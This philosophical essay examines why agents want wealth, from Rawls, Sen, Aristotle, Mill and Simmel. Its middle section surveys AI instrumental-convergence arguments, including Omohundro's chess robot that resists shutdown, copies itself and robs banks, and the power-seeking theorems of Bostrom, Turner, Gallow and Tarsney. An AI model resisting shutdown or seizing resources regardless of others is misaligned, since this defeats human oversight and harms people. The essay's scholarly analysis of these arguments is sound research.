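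In the 1982 essay, Rawls started from what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate on fair terms throughout their lives, and no longer from what everyone wants. In his view, such citizens have an interest in developing a sense of justice and the ability to form, pursue and change a view of what makes a life good. Primary goods are the conditions and means that people generally need for this. Rawls said that no survey of people's actual goals could settle what belongs on the list of primary goods, since it might find few goals shared by everyone.

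He compared citizens with patients. A doctor decides what a patient needs by asking what would restore his health, and badly wanting the wrong medicine doesn't make a patient need it. Similarly, a citizen may need a fair share of income and wealth even if he doesn't much want it, and strongly wanting more doesn't entitle him to more.

Wealth matters on this view partly because people change their minds. For example, a monk who leaves his monastery at fifty will need money for rent. Allen Buchanan argued in the 1970s that any rational person should allow for this possibility and therefore want wealth, which can serve whatever aims he later adopts. Kis objects with the example of an ascetic who works hard and gives away everything except what he needs to survive. If he saved in case he became a pleasure-seeker in old age, he would have less to give to people who are hungry now, whom he believes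 he ought to help.

Kis also recalls Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to grow conservative before he inherits it. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He would rather give up control of his future wealth than rely on being free to decline it later, because he expects that he would keep it.

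Kis is right that the ascetic has good reason not to save, but Rawls's later argument doesn't depend on his saving. If a society ensures that a fair income will be available to him at seventy, he can give away his wages at thirty and still have the means to change his life later. A claim on society can thus partly replace private wealth. The nobleman is a harder case, because he fears being free to revise his aims.

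In a book on Rawls, Thomas Pogge asks whether it is fair to build a theory on interests that most people hardly think about. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of his answers is that nearly everyone wants to succeed in their chosen aims, and the two abilities are part of that success or means to it. The reviewer suggests that Rawls's concern with income and wealth also becomes less about getting as much as possible. If the purpose of income and wealth is to let people develop and use these abilities, it makes sense to ask how much is enough, which brings Rawls's view closer to de Jasay's example of the boots.

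The change also narrowed the argument. In his later work, as Kis explains, Rawls addressed citizens of constitutional democracies who already share certain ideas about freedom and equality. Kis thinks this narrows the argument too much, because the theory can no longer be used to judge whether such a democracy is better than its rivals. Rawls no longer has to claim that even hermits want money, but he also can't establish that wealth would be useful to someone who rejects the idea of citizenship.

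### The same income and a wheelchair

Even people with identical aims may get different results from the same income. In his lecture "Equality of What?", published in 1980, the economist Amartya Sen objected that Rawls focused on goods and paid too little attention to what they do for people. Someone with a disability may need more money than others to do the same things, but would seem just as well off as anyone with the same income if we compared only incomes. Sen proposed looking instead at people's "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet their nutritional needs and take part in community life.

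Imagine two women who do the same job in the same town and take home £24,000 a year. Each spends £15,000 on rent, food and heating. The first walks to work and has £9,000 left. The second uses a powered wheelchair that cost £6,000 and will last five years, which is £1,200 a year, and servicing adds £300 a year. The local buses can't carry the chair, so she pays £10 for a taxi each way on 220 working days, or £4,400 a year. After these costs of £5,900, she has £3,100 left.

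She would need £29,900 a year to have as much left over as her colleague. If the town bought buses with ramps and she could replace the taxis with a £600 annual pass, she would have £6,900 left over without any rise in pay. What she can do with her income therefore depends on the buses as well as on her body. Even with a higher income, she still could not get into a cinema whose only entrance is up a flight of steps.

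A disabled person may want the same things as her colleague and enjoy them just as much, yet need more money to get them. This is different from valuing money more. Sen pointed out that someone who cares only about total happiness might give a disabled person less money, because she gets less pleasure from each pound. He thought this would make her worse off twice over, since she would have less money and also get less pleasure from each pound of it.

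In the 1982 essay, Rawls set special health needs aside so that he could first work out what is fair among people whose physical and mental abilities lie within a normal range, and then see whether the solution could be extended. He conceded that special needs would require a different or broader idea than primary goods, and suggested that Sen's capabilities might be an essential complement to them. This concession matters because almost everyone is a child, seriously ill or frail for part of life, which makes it hard to treat such needs as exceptions in a theory about complete lives.

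### A measure that people can check

Rawls had a practical reason for keeping to primary goods. People who disagree about what makes life worth living won't agree on how to measure a life's success, but they may agree on who has more income or whether everyone has the vote. Piper notes that each primary good is publicly quantifiable, at least in general terms. Rawls proposed that citizens settle questions of justice without the test of satisfaction that Robbins thought impossible.

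The 1982 essay illustrates this with two people on equal incomes. One is content with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A government that tried to satisfy them equally would have to give more to the wine lover. Rawls thought this would be unfair to the person who had learned to live on less. He argued that adults should take responsibility for their tastes, since they can shape them to some extent. He limited the idea to questions about a society's basic institutions. When we choose a birthday present, for example, we should consider what will please the person.

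His reply works much better for expensive tastes, such as a taste for wine, than for needs such as a wheelchair. The wheelchair user did not cultivate a taste for taxis, and she can't adjust her aims to a cheaper way of getting to work if there isn't one. The price of the chair, the taxi receipts and the missing ramps are also as public as her salary, so anybody can see the difference without looking into her mind. The need for a public measure is therefore a good reason to reject satisfaction as the standard, but a weaker reason to reject Sen's.

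Sen's approach has its own problem, which is that people with different plans of life will disagree about which abilities matter most. A council that can afford either ramps on the buses or a lift at the library, for example, has to decide whether getting to work matters more than getting to books. Rawls has a version of this problem too, because he has to weigh income against authority and self-respect when he decides who is worst off. The simplest form of his theory avoids it by counting only income and wealth, which gives the clear answer that the two women are exactly equal.

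## Whether an agent with unknown goals would seek resources

Rawls's choosers don't know their own aims, but they know that they are human. Artificial intelligence researchers have asked the harder question of whether we could predict that an agent would seek resources if we knew nothing about what it wanted.

### A robot that only wants to play chess

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates the argument and gives the reasons. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and pay chess tutors, so a harmless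 goal could give it a reason to rob banks. It would also want these resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the argument by combining two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful and would therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources among these means. He thought even the pi calculator would often have a reason to acquire physical resources without limit.

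LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom's claim is about most goals, much as Rawls's was about most plans of life, so a few such exceptions can't refute it. But "most goals" is hard to define when there are infinitely many, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically. They generally assume that agents follow expected utility theory, choosing whatever gives the highest average success.

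### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares published one of the first formal models in 2016. Their model, as Tarsney (2025) describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, divides the world into separate regions. At each step, the agent decides how to spread its resources across them, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent will have at the next step.

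An example shows why an agent in such a world might gather resources. Suppose it cares only about making paperclips in region A, has 10 units of resources and can turn each unit into one paperclip. Region B contains ore, and spending 4 units on mining there brings back 9. The agent can make 10 paperclips now, or mine first and have 15 units one step later. It should mine unless avoiding the delay is worth more to it than five extra paperclips. An agent that cared only about printing poems in region A would make the same choice. Neither agent would have any reason to spare a village on top of the ore, because each cares only about what it makes in region A.

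The example depends on its assumptions about the goal and the world. An agent that cared about the village might leave region B alone, and one that needed only 10 paperclips would gain nothing from the extra five units. If spending 4 units on mining brought back only 3, no agent of this kind would mine. Tarsney similarly thinks that such theorems can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and surroundings when they rest on substantial assumptions about either.

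### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function, which lists the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. To find out which moves suit most goals, they reshuffled a reward function's rewards among the states and counted how many of the reshuffled versions favoured each move.

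Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it will choose one of two corners and stay there. The three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3, in one of six possible orders. In two of these orders, shutdown is worth 3, so the agent should shut down. In the other four, one of the corners is worth 3, so it should enter the room. If the room had nine corners and all ten states had different values, the agent should enter in 90% of the possible orders.

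Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that the futures open to an agent after one move include a copy of those open after another, with different states in the matching places, and that the agent can reach each set of states only through the corresponding move. Then at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the first move as favour the second. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents.

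Money keeps options open. A woman with £100 can buy either shoes or a train ticket, but once she has bought the shoes she can't buy the ticket. To get the £100, however, she may have to work on a Saturday that she could have spent in just as many ways. The theorem implies that she should prefer the larger set of options, but it doesn't establish whether the £100 or the free Saturday gives her more of them.

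Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the theorem's result depends on the way we count states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent stays forever and does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would see one sheep as being as good as another, we can no longer treat every state as a separate thing to want, as the original argument about shutdown did.

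The same difficulty arises with shopping. A voucher for a shop that sells four hundred shades of white paint offers more options than one for a shop that sells only bread, boots and aspirin, but few hungry people would choose the paint voucher. We can't say which voucher gives a person more useful options without some idea of what people want.

Thorstad also objects that a reshuffled goal may not be likely. He would value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get a man who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most of the reshuffled versions will favour some crime. Thorstad is no more likely to commit one as a result, because he didn't get his values by a random shuffle. He thinks the same would be true of a machine that had learned its values from reasonably good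 training. This objection is strong when we know something about how an agent came to have its goals, but weaker when we know nothing, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Suppose Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Sia has no need to hoard resources, and doing so would delay the milk. One example can't show what most goals would favour, so Gallow draws Sia's desires at random.

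Gallow lists every way the world could turn out and gives each a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The average is the same for every outcome, and a number far above it is as likely as one equally far below. Knowing Sia's attitude to some outcomes doesn't help us predict its attitude to the rest. He then describes a decision and asks how likely each act is to have the highest expected value for Sia.

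If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, either act is equally likely to be preferred. For any set of desires that favors gathering resources over leaving them alone, there is an equally likely mirror image in which every high number is low and every low number is high, which reverses the preference. The same reasoning applies to any two acts, so gathering resources has no special advantage.

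With three or more acts, or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average of good and bad outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst option. If the values of outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an act's expected value has a standard deviation of σ√(Σp²), where the p's are the outcomes' probabilities. This is σ for a certain outcome, about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5σ for four equally likely ones. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

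In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, because a future Sia with different desires might choose things that the present one doesn't want. The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, knows in advance what they all are, and can take only one. If it cares only about which prize it gets, the first day's prize will be its favourite one time in ten, and it will wait the other nine times.

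Resource acquisition is not among the three biases, and having more choices later is different from being rich or even staying alive. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills it one time in six but otherwise gives it the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger, because doing so may lead to more decisions.

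Gallow acknowledges that gaining resources can also mean gaining later choices. Suppose that Sia can either take £100, which it could spend in three ways, or refuse it and go home. If the values Sia places on these four outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, there is a three in four chance that it will prefer the best of the three purchases to going home, so it will probably take the money. But if Sia has to work for an afternoon to earn the £100, and could have spent that afternoon in three other ways, the odds are even. An agent can therefore be biased towards having more options without being biased towards money, because earning money often means giving up other options.

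Gallow's result also depends on how he defines ignorance. Because he draws each number separately, Sia might love getting milk with £100 in the bank and hate getting the same milk with £50 in the bank. People who want milk are rarely like that, and an agent that cared only about the milk would find money more useful than a random Sia does. Gallow allows such desires because real agents can care about how they get things as well as what they get. An agent that loves calculating pi may not want to stop to gather resources, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits. If we rule out desires like this, we are assuming that we know something about the agent.

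### Power that nobody can rank

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom's thesis than Gallow is. He also considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about how the goals are drawn. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or to change how probable they are. In the simplest case, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could do everything it could do in the other, and something more.

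For example, £10,000 in cash gives a person more power than £10,000 in vouchers for a furniture shop, provided the shop takes cash at the same prices. Someone who wants only that shop's chairs will be indifferent, and anyone who wants something else will prefer the cash. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position in such a case. If one position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might have this effect, though he admits that this idealises them quite a bit.

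Few real choices are this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose a ministry will post an official to one of four towns, each equally likely. She can have one town removed, which raises the chance of each of the others to 1/3, or she can have one town's chance raised to 1/2, which lowers each of the others to 1/6. If she would be happy in every town but one, removing that town guarantees her a happy posting, while raising the chance of a town she likes gives her only a 5/6 chance of one. But if she would be happy in only one town, removing another gives her a 1/3 chance of going there, while raising its chance gives her 1/2.

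We can't say which choice gives her more power until we know how many of the towns she likes. Tarsney uses a choice with this structure to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will do when we know so little about their goals. Similarly, a secure pension suits someone who would be content with most lives and fears only poverty, while a share in a risky business suits someone who would be content only with a great fortune.

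The difficulty matters less for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close, and seeking power can mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life". The thesis may therefore predict little about agents who live among many rivals, including people who try to get rich.

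An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that if any of them asked for different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Wealth is usually harder to share, because two people can't both spend the same pound.

### When an agent already has enough

Whether more resources are worth pursuing depends on how much the agent already has, what it wants and what it would have to give up to get more. Suppose an agent with r units has a success score of r/10, up to a maximum of 1. Its goal is satiable, since ten units achieve it completely. The agent can acquire five more units, but doing so subtracts 0.1 from its score. The table compares it with two other agents that have the same opportunity.

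| Goal | Units held | Success now | Success with five more units, less the cost | Worth acquiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable at ten units | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Yes |
| Satiable at ten units | 10 | 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | No |
| Success is r/10 without limit | 10 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 | Yes |
| Success is r/10 without limit | 1,000 | 100 | 100.5 − 0.1 = 100.4 | Yes |
| To own nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | No |

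The agent with the satiable goal should acquire the five units if it has fewer than nine. At exactly nine, they would add 0.1 to its success, the same amount it gives up to acquire them, and above nine they would add less than that. The agent whose success is r/10 without limit always gains 0.5 from five more units, so it should keep acquiring them as long as it gives up less than 0.5 each time. Bostrom's pi calculator is like this if more resources always mean more digits. The agent that aims to own nothing should refuse the units even if they are free.

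A goal with no upper limit does not always lead to endless accumulation. Suppose an agent's success is the natural logarithm of r, the number of units of resources it has, as in Bernoulli's rule. More resources always increase its success, but by less and less. Once it has about 48 units, five more add less than 0.1, so it should stop if acquiring them still reduces its success by 0.1.

Risk can still give an agent with a satiable goal a reason to acquire more than it needs. Suppose it has the ten units it needs, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a thief will take five of them. Its expected success is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. With five more units in reserve, it would succeed fully even after a theft, so it would end up with 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for acquiring them. It should therefore acquire the reserve. Another five units would add nothing unless it expected more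 thefts.

The philosopher Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis seems convincing partly because it doesn't specify what extreme wealth is being compared with. Almost any agent will do better with vast resources than with none, but far fewer will do better with vast resources than with moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and if they want to be middle class, the million could even get in the way. Sharadin adds that if everyone, including machines, had a basic income, few agents would have to choose between a fortune and nothing.

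Sharadin argues that nobody has given a reason to think that most of the goals a superintelligent machine could have are more like calculating pi than buying gum, and that people who claim to know nothing about a machine's goals can't assume it. That is fair, but if we know nothing about its goals, we also can't assume that most of them would be satiable. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That may be a good reason for caution, but it isn't a prediction that agents in general will want to be rich.

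### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be useful to an agent to the claim that it will probably seek them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. In terms of the table, he would gain from having the extra units, but he would have to give up too much to get them.

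Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent machine would face much lower costs. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying a machine's costs will be low assumes something about its desires. His answer is only partly convincing. A machine that could earn a million pounds in a second would lose less time than Gallow would, whatever it wanted to do with the time. But being clever wouldn't make it mind the work, or the harm it might do to other people, any less.

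That harm is central to Thorstad's version of the objection. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. That doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to rob banks because it cares only about chess, whereas Thorstad isn't willing to pursue one goal at the expense of all his others.

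Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the more basic assumption that an agent can score every possible outcome. Real situations involve too many interacting variables for any physical computer to work out a complete utility function, and he concludes that this rules out instrumental convergence. That conclusion seems too strong, because people can't work out such a function either, yet most can see that savings would help if they lost their jobs. His claim that the theorems describe an idealised agent is more convincing.

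The theorems and their critics agree that resources are useful to agents with many different goals, and harmless to most others, if an agent gives up nothing to get them and can ignore any it doesn't need. But whether an agent will pursue resources depends on how much it already has, what it would have to give up and whether it minds how it gets them. No theorem about unknown goals can supply those facts, but researchers can look for them in people and, by measuring the models' choices, in language models.

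## How wealth comes to be wanted for its own sake

An agent that wants resources only for what they can do has a reason to stop acquiring them once more would add nothing. But a miser with a million pounds in the bank and no plans to spend any of it still wants more. Philosophers have tried to explain how anyone comes to want money for its own sake, and they disagree about whether the miser is making a mistake.

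### A household's stores and a merchant's coins

Aristotle observed in *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, that a shoe has two uses, wearing and exchange, but that people make shoes for wearing. He thought the same was true of every possession, and he used the point to distinguish two ways of getting wealth.

The head of a household gets grain, oil and tools for the family to use, and that use limits how much he needs. Aristotle compared property to the instruments of a craft, which are never unlimited in number or size. A weaver with one loom has no use for a thousand shuttles. The Athenian statesman Solon had written in a poem that riches have no limit, and Aristotle disagreed.

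A trader who aims at money itself has no such limit. Aristotle explained this by comparing money with medicine. A doctor wants his patient to be as healthy as possible, but he gives only as much medicine as health requires. The trader treats money as the doctor treats health, so no amount is too much for him. If he treated it like medicine, as a means to something else, he would want only as much as that purpose required.

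Aristotle gave two reasons why people mistakenly want wealth for its own sake. Householders and traders both use money, so people easily confuse their aims, and some householders conclude that their job is to increase their money, or at least never to lose any. Others are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well". Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. They may even turn courage or medical skill into ways of making money.

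These explanations fit different people. A man who wants endless banquets still wants money as a means and would lose interest in it if banquets were free. A man who can't bear to see his savings shrink may never give a banquet. Aristotle's remark about unlimited desires explains the first man much better than the second.

In the myth Aristotle cites, Midas has all the gold he could want but starves because his food turns to gold. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, takes the story to show how far removed money is from anything good. Coins are useful only when we exchange them for things like bread, and bread is good only when it supports a life of virtuous activity. On Thakkar's reading, possessions count as true wealth for Aristotle only while they contribute to such a life. This is a stricter version of Xenophon's view that a flute is wealth only to someone who can use it.

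Trade is harder to classify than Aristotle's distinction suggests. A farmer who sells oil to buy a plough ends up with something to use, while a merchant who buys cloth to resell at a profit ends up with more money, which he can use to trade again. Aristotle disapproved of the merchant's business and hated lending at interest even more. But the merchant may be trading to buy grain for his family for the winter, in which case he also wants the money for something to use.

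DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, argues that Aristotle did not condemn trade of this kind, because the needs of the household still limit it. He admits that this is puzzling, since the merchant is doing what Aristotle called unnatural. He suggests that the trade only looks unnatural, because the family eventually spends the money on things it uses. Thakkar also grants that accumulating money can be part of supplying a household.

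If they are right, we have to know what would make a trader stop. Aristotle tells a story about the philosopher Thales, whose neighbours mocked him for being poor. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest, hired all the olive presses in Chios and Miletus cheaply during the winter, and rented them out at harvest time at whatever price he liked. Anyone who met him only then would have thought he loved money, but he wanted to show that philosophers could easily be rich and had other ambitions.

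The limit also depends on what a good life is. DesRoches thinks Aristotle set one standard, regardless of what people wanted, for everyone capable of such a life, by which Aristotle meant free male citizens. People who don't share his standard may need far more. A woman who wants to build hospitals can use another million pounds as long as there are sick people without beds, even if she doesn't love money.

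### Mill's glittering pebbles

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He therefore had to explain why people seem to want other things, including money, for their own sake.

John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it buys. Because it helps them satisfy so many desires, they come to associate it with all of them, and eventually they enjoy simply having it. Suppose a boy earns coins by delivering newspapers and spends them on cinema tickets, football boots and presents. After a few years, a full jar of coins may please him even when he has nothing in mind to buy.

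Mill thought the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and may keep growing while a person's other desires fade. He believed people come to love power and fame in the same way, but that these, unlike money, bring a little pleasure of their own from the start. Once a man loves money, it is part of his happiness, as music is for a music lover, so having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy.

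Mill did not think there was anything wrong with the mind of a man who loves money for its own sake. He thought people learn to love virtue for its own sake by the same process, and that life would offer few pleasures if we could never come to enjoy things that were once merely useful. But he also thought that loving money often makes a person harmful to his neighbours, while loving virtue makes him a blessing to them. He would therefore tolerate the love of money only until it did more harm than good to the general happiness.

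He also noticed that people keep doing things out of habit after they have stopped wanting to. A retired shopkeeper may still save half his pension every Friday but take no pleasure in the balance.

### Whether coins can be part of happiness

G. E. Moore attacked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had said that people desire only pleasure as an end, then admitted that they desire money as an end, and tried to escape the contradiction by calling money a part of their happiness. But if happiness is pleasure, the coins would have to be part of a pleasant feeling, which Moore thought as absurd as believing that a cab-horse is St Paul's Cathedral. He accused Mill of destroying the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory depended.

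Henry Sidgwick, an earlier utilitarian, read the passage more charitably. He thought Mill had worded it loosely because Mill was writing for a wide audience. Mill also called such things "sources" of happiness, which Sidgwick considered closer to what Mill meant. On this reading, Mill was contrasting a person who values money only for what it buys with a miser, who gets pleasure just from knowing that he has it.

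Sidgwick's reading removes the contradiction, but it makes money a means again, to a pleasant feeling. Suppose a banker steals all of a miser's money and sends him false statements for the rest of his life. The miser will feel as much pleasure as he would have felt anyway. If that pleasure were all he wanted, he would have no reason to object to the plan beforehand, but he surely would object. Mill might answer that the miser finds the thought of being robbed painful, but it is painful because he wants to keep his money.

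Moore also objected that Mill confused what people desire with what is worth desiring, and Sidgwick's reading doesn't answer this objection. Even if Mill is right about how the boy with the jar came to love coins, he hasn't shown that coins are worth desiring for their own sake.

### Why money more than other tools

People could come to love any useful thing by association, but they rarely hoard ordinary tools such as hammers. In *Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Simmel tried to explain why money, more than anything else, comes to be wanted for its own sake.

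Simmel called money the purest example of a tool, because it has no particular purpose. A £20 note can buy a hammer, a shirt or a train ticket, so he thought it was worth as much as any one of these plus the value of being able to choose. Its owner can also choose when to spend it. Fish caught in the summer will not keep until the winter, and furs are no use before then, but money is as useful today as it will be in six months, at least while prices are steady.

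Simmel also thought that people have a practical reason to forget what their money is for. We have only so much attention, so the best way to finish a long task is to concentrate on the next step as if it were the goal. A shipbuilder saving for a crane will probably get it sooner if she thinks about this month's invoices than if she daydreams about the crane. In a modern economy many tasks have many steps, and getting money is usually one of them. A person may therefore have good reason to concentrate on money for forty years, and by the time he has enough, he may be unable to think of any goal beyond it.

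Money has no hidden qualities, so a man who wants only to have it gets exactly what he wanted. A man who longs for a yacht, by contrast, may buy one and find that it makes him seasick. But Simmel thought that people who expect wealth itself to make them happy will be badly disappointed once they have it.

Simmel used similar reasoning to explain why some people become misers in old age. As physical pleasures and ideals lose their appeal, the desire for power may be all that remains, and money is power that its owner has not yet used. He doubted that old misers are saving for their heirs, because they become less willing to part with their money as they age. This is weak evidence, because a frail person who fears years of nursing bills would also become less willing to part with savings.

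### Misers, spendthrifts, ascetics and cynics

Normally, a person gets money, spends it and enjoys what he has bought. Simmel's miser stops once he has the money. In the purest case, he doesn't even daydream about what he could buy, because he enjoys the power to buy things, which he would lose by spending the money. Simmel compared the miser's feeling to loving someone so admirable that knowing them is enough.

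Some people are easily mistaken for misers. Some will give away a hundred marks without hesitation but can't throw away a piece of string, because they care about the string itself and hardly think about its price. Others can't bear to waste anything they have paid for. Simmel mentions a thrifty mother whose children teased her that she would finish the family's leftover medicine after an illness. Drinking it would not have improved her health or saved any money, since the medicine was already paid for.

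The spendthrift enjoys the moment of spending more than what he buys. When a lady returned a diamond worth 4,000 or 5,000 francs to the Prince de Conti, he had it crushed and used the powder to dry the ink on his reply. Simmel pointed out that the gesture was impressive only because the diamond was expensive. He concluded that money matters as much to the spendthrift as to the miser, which helps explain why the same person is often both.

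Simmel thought that many ascetics who refused money were far from indifferent to it. The first Christians may not have cared about possessions, but the early Buddhist monks took elaborate precautions against money. A monk who accepted gold or silver had to do penance before the community and hand the money to a friendly layman, who bought necessities with it. If no layman was nearby, a monk whom the others trusted to be free of desire had to throw it away. The Franciscans went further and treated poverty as a treasure. Simmel thought they had made poverty an end in itself by the same process that makes money an end for the miser.

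Cynics and blasé people, in Simmel's sense, may be very rich without loving money. A cynic notices that honour, talent and beauty all have a market price, like groceries, and enjoys concluding that nothing is really higher than anything else. Simmel thought cynics were especially common around stock exchanges, where large sums change hands quickly. A blasé person sees the same things for sale and finds them all equally dull.

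These portraits are perceptive. They show that two people may refuse the same £10,000 for opposite reasons, one because money bores him and the other because it frightens him. But Simmel supported them with proverbs, anecdotes and analogies, which a writer can find for almost any claim. He also attributed a supposed special Jewish interest in money to centuries of monotheism, without first asking whether the stereotype was true.

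### Whether the miser is mistaken

A miser may be wrong about the facts, for example if he thinks his savings will make him happy when they only make him anxious. But suppose he knows he will never spend the money and wants it anyway. Aristotle would say he has mistaken a means for an end. Simmel was more lenient. He thought every goal looks like a step towards something else once we have reached it, so any choice of a final end is somewhat arbitrary, though he still considered it irrational to choose money.

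A stricter argument against the miser is that only things with independent worth can be good as ends. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard attributes this kind of view to Moore, who held that a thing is good as an end when it has intrinsic goodness. This property depends only on the thing's own nature, in Moore's view, so the thing would keep it even if nothing else existed. A banknote alone in the universe would just be printed paper, so if Moore was right, the miser treats as an end something whose value depends entirely on other things.

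Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, disagreed with Moore. She argued that philosophers often confuse the question of whether we value a thing for its own sake or as a means with the question of whether its value comes from the thing itself or from something outside it, though Moore had kept the two apart. If the answers can differ, a thing may be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Philosophers call this conditional final value. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., gives the example of mementos, such as a widow's wedding ring, which we value because they connect us to someone we care about.

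Korsgaard suggested that a thing could be good as an end because somebody takes an interest in it. But she thought that value comes from rational choice, so a miser's love of money would make money good as an end only if his choice was rational.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) agree with her conclusion but think her argument misses the point. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces are, even though people agreed on the rules. In the same way, we may value a painting only for its colours and shapes, even if it would have no value unless people cared about paintings. Its value would then rest on the painting's own features.

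Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer examples in which we value a thing for its relation to something or someone else, such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Someone might object that an admirer wants the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that the wish for a connection may explain why the admirer cares about the dress, but she still cares about the dress itself.

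A miser could say something similar about his money. He would presumably stop wanting his banknotes if the government cancelled them, just as the admirer would lose interest in the dress if she learned that Diana had never owned it. He values the notes because they can buy things, but he can consistently value them as more than a means of buying things.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the admirer would not exchange the dress for an identical copy, while the miser will happily exchange one £20 note for another. He is attached to having a certain amount of money, not to particular notes. This fits the view of Tucker, who in *From an Axiological Standpoint* rejects the case for conditional final value and argues that only states of affairs can be ends. We can aim to talk to Lucy or learn from her, but Lucy herself can't be a goal. On this view, the miser's end is that he has a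 million pounds which other people would accept. The power to buy things is then part of what he values, and we have to ask whether that state of affairs is good if he will never use the power.

A miser can be consistent and still be wrong, because people can consistently value things that aren't worth valuing. The best argument against him is probably what he gives up. If he sits in a cold house and never visits his sister because of the train fare, he values a few more pounds above warmth and her company, and few people would agree with him. A miser who gives up nothing he cares about and harms nobody is much harder to criticise.

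### What these accounts predict

If Aristotle was right, someone who wanted money for her plans will stop accumulating it once she can afford them, while someone with an equal fortune who wanted money for its own sake will carry on. Mill's account implies that nobody is born loving money, so a child who grew up where nothing was for sale should value coins no more than pebbles. It also implies that the love of money can outlast the desires that produced it.

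Simmel predicted that the more kinds of things money could buy, the more people would crave it. He expected little hoarding where goods spoil or are hard to sell, and he thought this was why people who eat what they grow are often generous to guests. As evidence, he cited an early writer who praised the ancient Mexicans' cocoa money because nobody could hoard it for long.

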